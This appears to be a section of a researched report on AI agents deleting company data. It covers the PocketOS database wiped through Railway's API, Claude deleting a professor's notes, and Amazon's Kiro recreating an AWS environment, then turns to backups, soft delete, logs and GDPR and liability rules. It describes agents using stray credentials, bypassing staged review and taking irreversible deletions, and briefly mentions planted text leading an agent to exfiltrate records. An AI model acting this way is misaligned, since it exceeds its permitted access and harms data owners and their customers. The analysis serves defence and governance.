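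The last column matters especially with agents, because they may use stray credentials, as happened at PocketOS. At the cloud provider Akamai, a single read-write permission for volumes also allows deleting them, and Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the deletion is irreversible.

Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps a volume's backups in separate containers called vaults, so the owner can restore the data to a new volume if someone deletes the original. But an agent whose token can delete the volume may also be able to delete the vault. In that case, the backup gives little protection unless the owner has blocked the deletion of backups.

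### Railway's two ways to delete a volume

Railway already had soft delete when the agent destroyed PocketOS's volume. In March 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) announced a delay before whole projects were deleted. Volume deletions remained permanent until August, when Railway (2025) gave users 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with a single click.

Railway had built this delay into the dashboard, the web pages where people manage their projects, instead of into the deletion itself, so a program that deleted a volume through the API destroyed it at once. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately.

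Railway's support staff knew about the difference before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April 2026, 11 days earlier, a customer was trying to repair a database service that had two conflicting volumes. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting one of them through the API and discovering that it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only dashboard deletions, and quoted the API documentation's warning that the deletion was permanent. The customer wrote "I deleted" and didn't mention an agent, so this was probably a person's mistake. The thread doesn't show whether anyone at Railway had considered what agents might do with the same API.

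The customer also asked for any backup Railway might hold, and the employee offered none. Around March, another employee had told a customer that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes, according to *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026). Yet Railway recovered PocketOS's database, and Abdelwahab says that its disaster backups cover even users who have never configured backups of their own. Railway may reserve these backups for its own hardware failures, or its support staff may not have known about them, but either way customers could not count on getting one.

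After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, as it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). The agent's request had also triggered the deletion of the volume's backups, and Railway added a delay to that step too. In August, Railway's support bot told a customer in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including staff, could shorten the delay. An agent with a powerful token can therefore request a deletion but can't make it happen sooner.

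Other companies' soft-delete features have covered the API from the start. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes a feature that lets users delete and restore resources through the dashboard, the API or the command line, and lets administrators control who may delete or restore each type of resource.

Railway's grace period protects a volume but not necessarily its contents. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (May 2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply said the grace period applied if the customer had deleted the old volume, but not if they had wiped it. In another thread, *Volume data loss*, a customer who had never set up backups had empty database tables on a healthy volume. An agent with a database password could cause the same loss without asking Railway to delete anything.

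Railway still warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and it recommends exporting the database separately. The export needs to be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach it, or the agent could delete it too.

Soft delete can also confuse the person or program that requests a deletion. Railway continues to list a volume during the 48 hours. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon took this to mean that the deletion had failed and kept retrying. An agent could make the same mistake and try a more drastic method. A label in the list showing when the volume will disappear would make this less likely.

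### Late discovery and lost work

Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and someone notices at 09:00 on Monday. The time between them is

6 + 24 + 24 + 9 = 63 hours

If an agent deleted data at 18:00 on Friday and nobody noticed until 09:00 on Monday, a 48-hour recovery window would have closed 15 hours earlier. A 72-hour window would be long enough, but not if Monday were a holiday and nobody noticed until Tuesday morning, 87 hours after the deletion. Railway emails the owner a restoration link when it schedules a deletion, which helps if the owner reads the email over the weekend, but an agent that manages the mailbox might archive it first.

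People usually notice quickly when a live database disappears, because their customers can't use the service. They might not miss a folder of old contracts for months, and by then a recovery window of a few days would have expired.

An owner who restores data from a backup still loses whatever changed between the last good backup and the deletion. University of Michigan's *Container Service* starts its daily backups at 1 a.m. If it copied everything instantly, a deletion at 6 p.m. would lose 17 hours of work, and one just before the next backup would lose almost 24. If the most recent backup had failed, either deletion would lose another 24 hours of work. Backups used to be optional, but the university has included them for every project since July 2026 because a prototype that doesn't need them may later become a production system.

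Late discovery can increase the loss, because services tend to keep frequent backups for a shorter time. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Suppose a company uses all three schedules, and an agent empties some tables without wiping the volume:

| Time until someone notices | Newest earlier backup sure to remain | Most work lost from those tables |
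|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 days | Daily | 1 day |
| Up to about 3 weeks | Weekly | 1 week |
| Up to about 2 months | Monthly | About 1 month |

The first limit is five days instead of six because the last good daily backup might be a day old when the deletion happens. The other limits are shorter than the storage periods for the same reason.

Point-in-time recovery can reduce the loss to minutes or less. The database keeps a continuous record of its changes, so the owner can restore it to just before the deletion. Railway restores the data to a separate copy and leaves the live database unchanged, so the owner can move only the missing tables across and keep the work done since the deletion.

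### Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and Baude's current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the files were recovered through the cloud storage service Dropbox.

Карпенко (2026), in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*, quotes Baude's post on X in Russian translation. Baude wrote that the deletion happened during lunch and that he recovered the data with another company's application. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, on a small AI news site, that this was Dropbox's version history.

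Baude could recover the notes because Dropbox had kept the earlier files. Synchronisation alone would not have saved them, because it normally copies deletions to the online folder. In the September case in which Claude Code deleted a live project, the Git history was on the same disk as the files, and the agent's script damaged both.

Cross believes Dropbox's version history was well out of Claude's reach. This is plausible if Claude could only change files on Baude's computer, but Cross notes that nobody has disclosed how it got access to those files. If Claude could use a browser signed in to Dropbox, it might have been able to delete the earlier versions too.

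### The lost television edit

The broadcaster TV4 found that human error, with no AI involved, had deleted the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that an AI agent deleted it. That claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

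TV4 made its denial on the record after an investigation, so this case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent unless better evidence appears. It is still useful evidence about backups, because TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was that the backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to start again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work.

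None of these reports explains why the backup failed. A restore test can reveal many such faults before anyone needs the copy. The tester restores the backup to a separate location, opens a sample of the files, compares the number and size of the restored files with the originals, and records how long the restore takes. A message that the backup program has finished is weaker evidence that the backup works, because the program may have skipped a folder or saved files that nobody can open. For a television series, the test would include opening both the edit and the footage. If a company tests once a month, a backup that breaks the day after a test could go unnoticed for almost a month.

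### Staged changes

Staged changes let a person stop a deletion before it happens. The software collects the proposed changes, shows how they would alter the system, and applies them only when someone approves. In Railway's dashboard, removing a database has no effect until the user deploys the change, and the user can discard it and keep the other changes. Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent also stages destructive operations for review.

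Staging changes can also protect backups. When a user switches off point-in-time recovery for an ordinary database on Railway, the staged change includes deleting the archive. The user can remove that step and keep the archive.

Staging protects data only if the agent can't bypass it or approve its own changes. The PocketOS agent bypassed it by calling the API directly. A reviewer may also approve a long list of changes without noticing one deletion, so soft delete is still useful after approval.

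### Call logs

A call log records the time of each tool call, the identity that made it, the tool, its arguments and the result. After a deletion, the owner can use the log to find which items to restore and to what point in time. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April could give Railway the volume's identifier and the approximate time, 20:40 UTC. Without a log, a company whose agent had made thousands of calls overnight might not be able to provide those details.

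Logs can also help people notice a deletion sooner. If the company's software sends an alert for every deletion in production, someone on duty could learn of the Friday deletion within minutes and have nearly the whole 48 hours to reverse it. The company should store the log where the agent can't edit it. The logging software should also remove any passwords or personal data from a call's arguments before saving the record.

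The owner can learn from a deletion log that a file is gone, but the log rarely contains the deleted data, so the owner still needs a copy to restore the file.

### Stolen data and duties to erase

Backups can't reverse exfiltration. If an agent sends a salary file to an outsider, the company still has the file but can't take back the outsider's copy. It can replace a leaked password, but not an employee's salary history. Backups also give an agent or a thief more places to find data, and an old backup may contain files that the company has since removed from its live system.

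Keeping backups can conflict with privacy laws that require companies to erase personal data in some circumstances. A record that a company erases from its live database could remain in a monthly backup for up to three months on Railway's schedule, or for years in write-once storage with a seven-year lock. But the company may also have a legal duty to restore access to data (see the next section), so it can't avoid the conflict by keeping no backups.

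A company can store personal data for shorter periods and keep a minimal list of erased records so that it can erase them again after restoring a backup. It can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the data, which makes even write-once copies unreadable. The keys need as much protection as the backups, because an agent that deletes them makes every copy useless.

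## Downtime, legal duties and liability

A data owner who gets every file back may still have lost money. While the data is missing, the service may stop and staff may have to rebuild records by hand. Customers can have losses too, and the data owner may have to pay for an investigation and notify the people affected.

### What the PocketOS deletion cost

Some reports, including an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describe a 30-hour outage at PocketOS. The figure probably comes from a post that the founder, Crane, wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion. By then, he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The software was therefore down for less than 30 hours, but the recent data was missing for longer. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent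 from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday 26 April, about two days after the deletion.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days passed before the successful recovery began.

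| Cost | What happened at PocketOS | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted service | On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them | Rental firms and their customers |
| Rebuilt records | Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings | PocketOS and the rental firms |
| Billing errors | Newer customers were missing from the old backup, but the payment service Stripe still billed them | PocketOS and those customers |
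| Investigation | PocketOS documented the events and contacted lawyers | PocketOS |

Crane expected the billing repairs to take weeks. Sunday's recovery probably made some of that work unnecessary, but PocketOS then had to combine the recovered data with anything its customers had entered in the old copy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the outage effectively halted business for some clients. Crane describes firms that kept going with emergency manual work, and he doesn't estimate the financial cost.

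Customers' losses can be much larger than the supplier's. Suppose a software company charges 50 rental firms €300 a month each and refunds fees for any time its service is down. A two-day outage costs the company 50 × €300 × 2/30 = €1,000 in refunds. If two employees at each firm spend ten hours rebuilding bookings, at €25 an hour, the firms lose 50 × 2 × 10 × €25 = €25,000, of which the refunds cover 4%.

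### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

In February 2026, the Financial Times linked Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

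Amazon blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one region. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

These accounts are largely compatible, since Amazon explains why the agent was able to do what the newspaper describes. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not dispute the 13 hours or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it too, but an engineer might not have chosen to fix the fault that way. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates.

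The Financial Times and Amazon disagree more directly about a second outage. Amazon employees told the newspaper that it involved the agent Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

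Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the explanation of user error, but a company would also tighten access after a purely human mistake. Amazon built the agent, used it and ran the cloud service, so it had no other company to hold responsible. In the PocketOS incident, different companies had those roles.

### Accidental deletion under the GDPR

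Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration", or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can occur without an attacker and without anyone seeing the data, so an agent can cause one by mistakenly deleting or overwriting customers' addresses.

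Accidental deletion by an agent can probably count as a breach of security even if the agent used a valid token. Article 32 of the GDPR, on security, lists accidental destruction among the risks that companies must consider. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also gives accidental deletion as an example of a breach in its Guidelines 9/2022. The guidelines don't bind courts, but regulators are likely to follow them.

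The GDPR divides duties between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it for them. If the rental firms that used PocketOS had been European, they would have been the controllers of their drivers' data. PocketOS would have been their processor, and Railway a further processor working for PocketOS.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident, and to test their measures regularly. Backups, restore tests and call logs help to meet this duty. In a 2023 case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove it was adequate.

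Article 33 requires a controller to notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. The controller need not notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to create a risk to people's rights and freedoms, but it must still record the breach. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay, and the controller then decides whether to notify the regulator.

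A vendor whose agent handles personal data on a company's instructions is normally a processor. If the software runs entirely on the company's own computers, the vendor may never handle the data, so a processor's duties wouldn't apply to it. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use data becomes a controller for that use. An agent's mistaken deletion seems unlikely to count as such a decision by its vendor, but no court appears to have considered the question.

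### A deletion discovered on Monday

Suppose an agent at a European furniture shop deletes 20,000 customer records at 18:00 on Friday, and staff notice on Monday morning. The shop is the controller, and an outside cloud host stores the records.

| Time | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | The agent deletes the records | The 72 hours have not started |
| Monday 09:00 | Staff can't find the records and contact the host | The shop has to investigate promptly |
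| Monday 11:00 | The host confirms the deletion | The shop is aware of a breach, and the 72 hours start |
| Monday afternoon | The shop tests its backup and assesses the risk | The result determines whom it has to notify |
| Thursday 11:00 | The 72 hours end | The regulator should have the notice, unless a risk is unlikely |

The EDPB considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Staff who saw empty tables at 09:00 might already have been reasonably certain, so a cautious shop would count the 72 hours from then. If the host had discovered the deletion and told the shop at 14:00 on Saturday, the 72 hours would have ended at 14:00 on Tuesday. The GDPR sets no fixed deadline in hours for a processor to notify the controller, so a controller may want to set one in the contract.

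In the September 2026 case, as soon as its script finished, Claude Code told its user that it had broken something. If an agent sends such a message on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, it is unclear when the company became aware of the breach. Neither Article 33 nor the EDPB's guidelines deal with this situation. A regulator could argue that a company that leaves an agent running all weekend should arrange for someone to receive the agent's warnings.

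The risk assessment concerns the effect on customers, not on the shop. If the shop restores a complete backup by Monday afternoon, a risk to customers is unlikely and the shop probably only has to record the breach. If it has lost the delivery addresses for paid orders, it should probably notify the regulator. If a hospital lost medication records, the risk to patients would be high, and Article 34 would require the hospital to tell them too. The notice to patients has no fixed deadline but must go out without undue delay.

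The notice to the regulator describes the breach, its likely consequences, the measures taken and, where possible, the approximate number of people and records affected. A shop that doesn't have all these details by Thursday can notify on time and send the rest later.

### If the agent also copied the data

If planted text made the agent send the records to an outsider before deleting them, restoring a backup would no longer be enough to make a risk to customers unlikely. The risk would depend mainly on what the records contain and who received them. A list of sofa orders may be fairly harmless, but passwords or bank details could allow fraud. If those were leaked, the shop would probably have to tell customers quickly so that they could change their passwords or watch their accounts.

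Article 34 makes an exception for data that the recipient can't read, for example because the company encrypted it. The exception will seldom apply when an agent sends data out, because the storage service normally decrypts a file before the agent reads it, so the agent sends readable text.

The shop may also not know by Thursday whether anyone copied the data. A log of the agent's calls may show a message to an outside address, but it might not record an image request made by the user's browser, as in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. The shop can report the deletion on time, say that it is still investigating a possible leak, and update the regulator later.

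### The proposed 96-hour deadline

The 72-hour rule was still in force in early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* says the proposal would set a 96-hour deadline and focus on higher-risk incidents. According to Mondaq, a controller would have to notify the regulator only if a breach was likely to create a high risk to individuals.

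The furniture shop's deadline would move from Thursday to Friday. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports will still lack detail. The higher threshold could matter more, because the shop that lost its delivery addresses might no longer have to notify the regulator. Regulators would then learn of fewer accidental deletions.

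The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that disagreements within the Parliament's largest political group had put the Parliament's negotiations on hold.

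The member states also want each country to have a single entry point for reporting incidents. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) notes that this would replace the EU-wide one in the original proposal. Under a May draft, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026*, one notification would reach all the relevant authorities, and countries would have up to 30 months after the law takes effect to start using the entry points. Even if the law took effect in early 2027, some companies might have to report to each authority separately until mid-2029.

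### Other reporting rules

One deletion can fall under several laws. In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in important sectors, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers finance. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a disclosure rule for listed companies.

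| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | A significant incident, such as one that severely disrupts a service | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
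| HIPAA | Healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Forbidden access to, use or disclosure of unsecured health information | Notice to patients without unreasonable delay, within 60 days of discovery |
| SEC rule | Companies listed in the US | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | 4 business days after that judgement |

NIS2 and DORA cover interrupted services and lost data of any kind, so they can apply to a deletion that involves no personal data. Under the EU's detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Financial companies report under DORA instead. A bank that classifies a deletion as major at 13:00 on Monday has until 17:00 that day to send its first notice, almost three days before the furniture shop's deadline.

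When the SEC adopted its rule in 2023, it said that an accident can be a cybersecurity incident. HIPAA's notification rule is narrower. It concerns access to health information and its use or disclosure, so an accidental deletion that exposes nothing is usually not reportable under that rule. HIPAA separately requires backups of electronic health information.

### Regulators' guidance and enforcement

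The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop or use AI agents. The report creates no new duties. In a voluntary governance framework for agents published the same month, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommended limiting the tools and systems an agent can reach and having people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion.

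No regulator appears to have fined a company because an AI agent deleted or leaked personal data. The closest comparison may be a 2023 case that did not involve an agent, in which Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the healthcare company Centric Health €460,000 after a ransomware attack. The company permanently lost data on about 2,500 patients because no backup was available. A regulator could criticise missing backups in the same way if an agent had deleted the records, though it might treat a company more leniently if it had tested its backups and limited the agent's access.

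### Who should pay

No court appears to have decided who has to pay when an agent deletes or leaks a company's data. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his account, but the recovery reduced the losses PocketOS could claim. Four kinds of company could be responsible.

The strongest legal claims are usually against the company that uses the agent, because it chose the agent, gave it access and benefits from its work. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people who suffer damage from an infringement can claim compensation from the controller, which avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller can't avoid liability merely by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. The case concerned human staff, but a controller would probably also fail if it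 argued that its agent had ignored a prompt.

In a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve deleted data. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company was at fault.

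*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collects security executives' views on the PocketOS deletion. John Gallagher of Viakoo blames poor governance and says PocketOS put an agent in charge of a production database. That overstates the case against PocketOS, which had given the agent a task in staging. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the deletion an access control failure, which fits the known facts better. Viakoo and Keeper Security both sell security products, so they have an interest in customers buying more controls.

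A customer's case against the agent's vendor depends largely on what the vendor promised. A customer who relied on advertised guardrails like Cursor's might claim for breach of contract or misleading advertising. The vendor could reply that the customer had left a powerful credential where the agent could use it, or had switched off approvals. A court would need to know which protections were active and what limits the vendor had documented.

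Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace asks how far AI developers should have to provide guardrails that a model can't disregard. Developers can train a model to be more careful, and they may know of its dangerous tendencies before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But they usually can't see what a customer's access tokens permit or which database holds the only copy of the data. Holding developers liable for every deletion would make them responsible for settings they don't control, but if they were fully exempt, they would have less reason to fix faults that affect many customers.

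Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" for the PocketOS deletion, but he also acknowledged that Railway's API lacked a delay, which was part of Railway's own design. In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect, so neither the delay Railway has since added nor Amazon's new peer review would count as an admission of fault.

Contracts may settle many disputes before a court considers these arguments. Suppliers' standard terms often cap liability at the fees paid over the previous year, exclude lost profits and make the customer responsible for backups. If a company paid €3,600 a year and lost €100,000, such a cap would leave it with at least €96,400 of the loss. Companies can negotiate higher caps for data loss, a deadline for breach notices and a promised recovery time. Contracts between companies can't remove an individual's right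 to compensation under the GDPR.

Consumers in the EU will also be able to claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction or corruption of data caused by a defective product, and a contract can't exclude that liability. The developer of a defective component, which might include an AI model, can also be liable. The directive covers only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it could help someone who lost family photographs to a defective agent but not a company like PocketOS.
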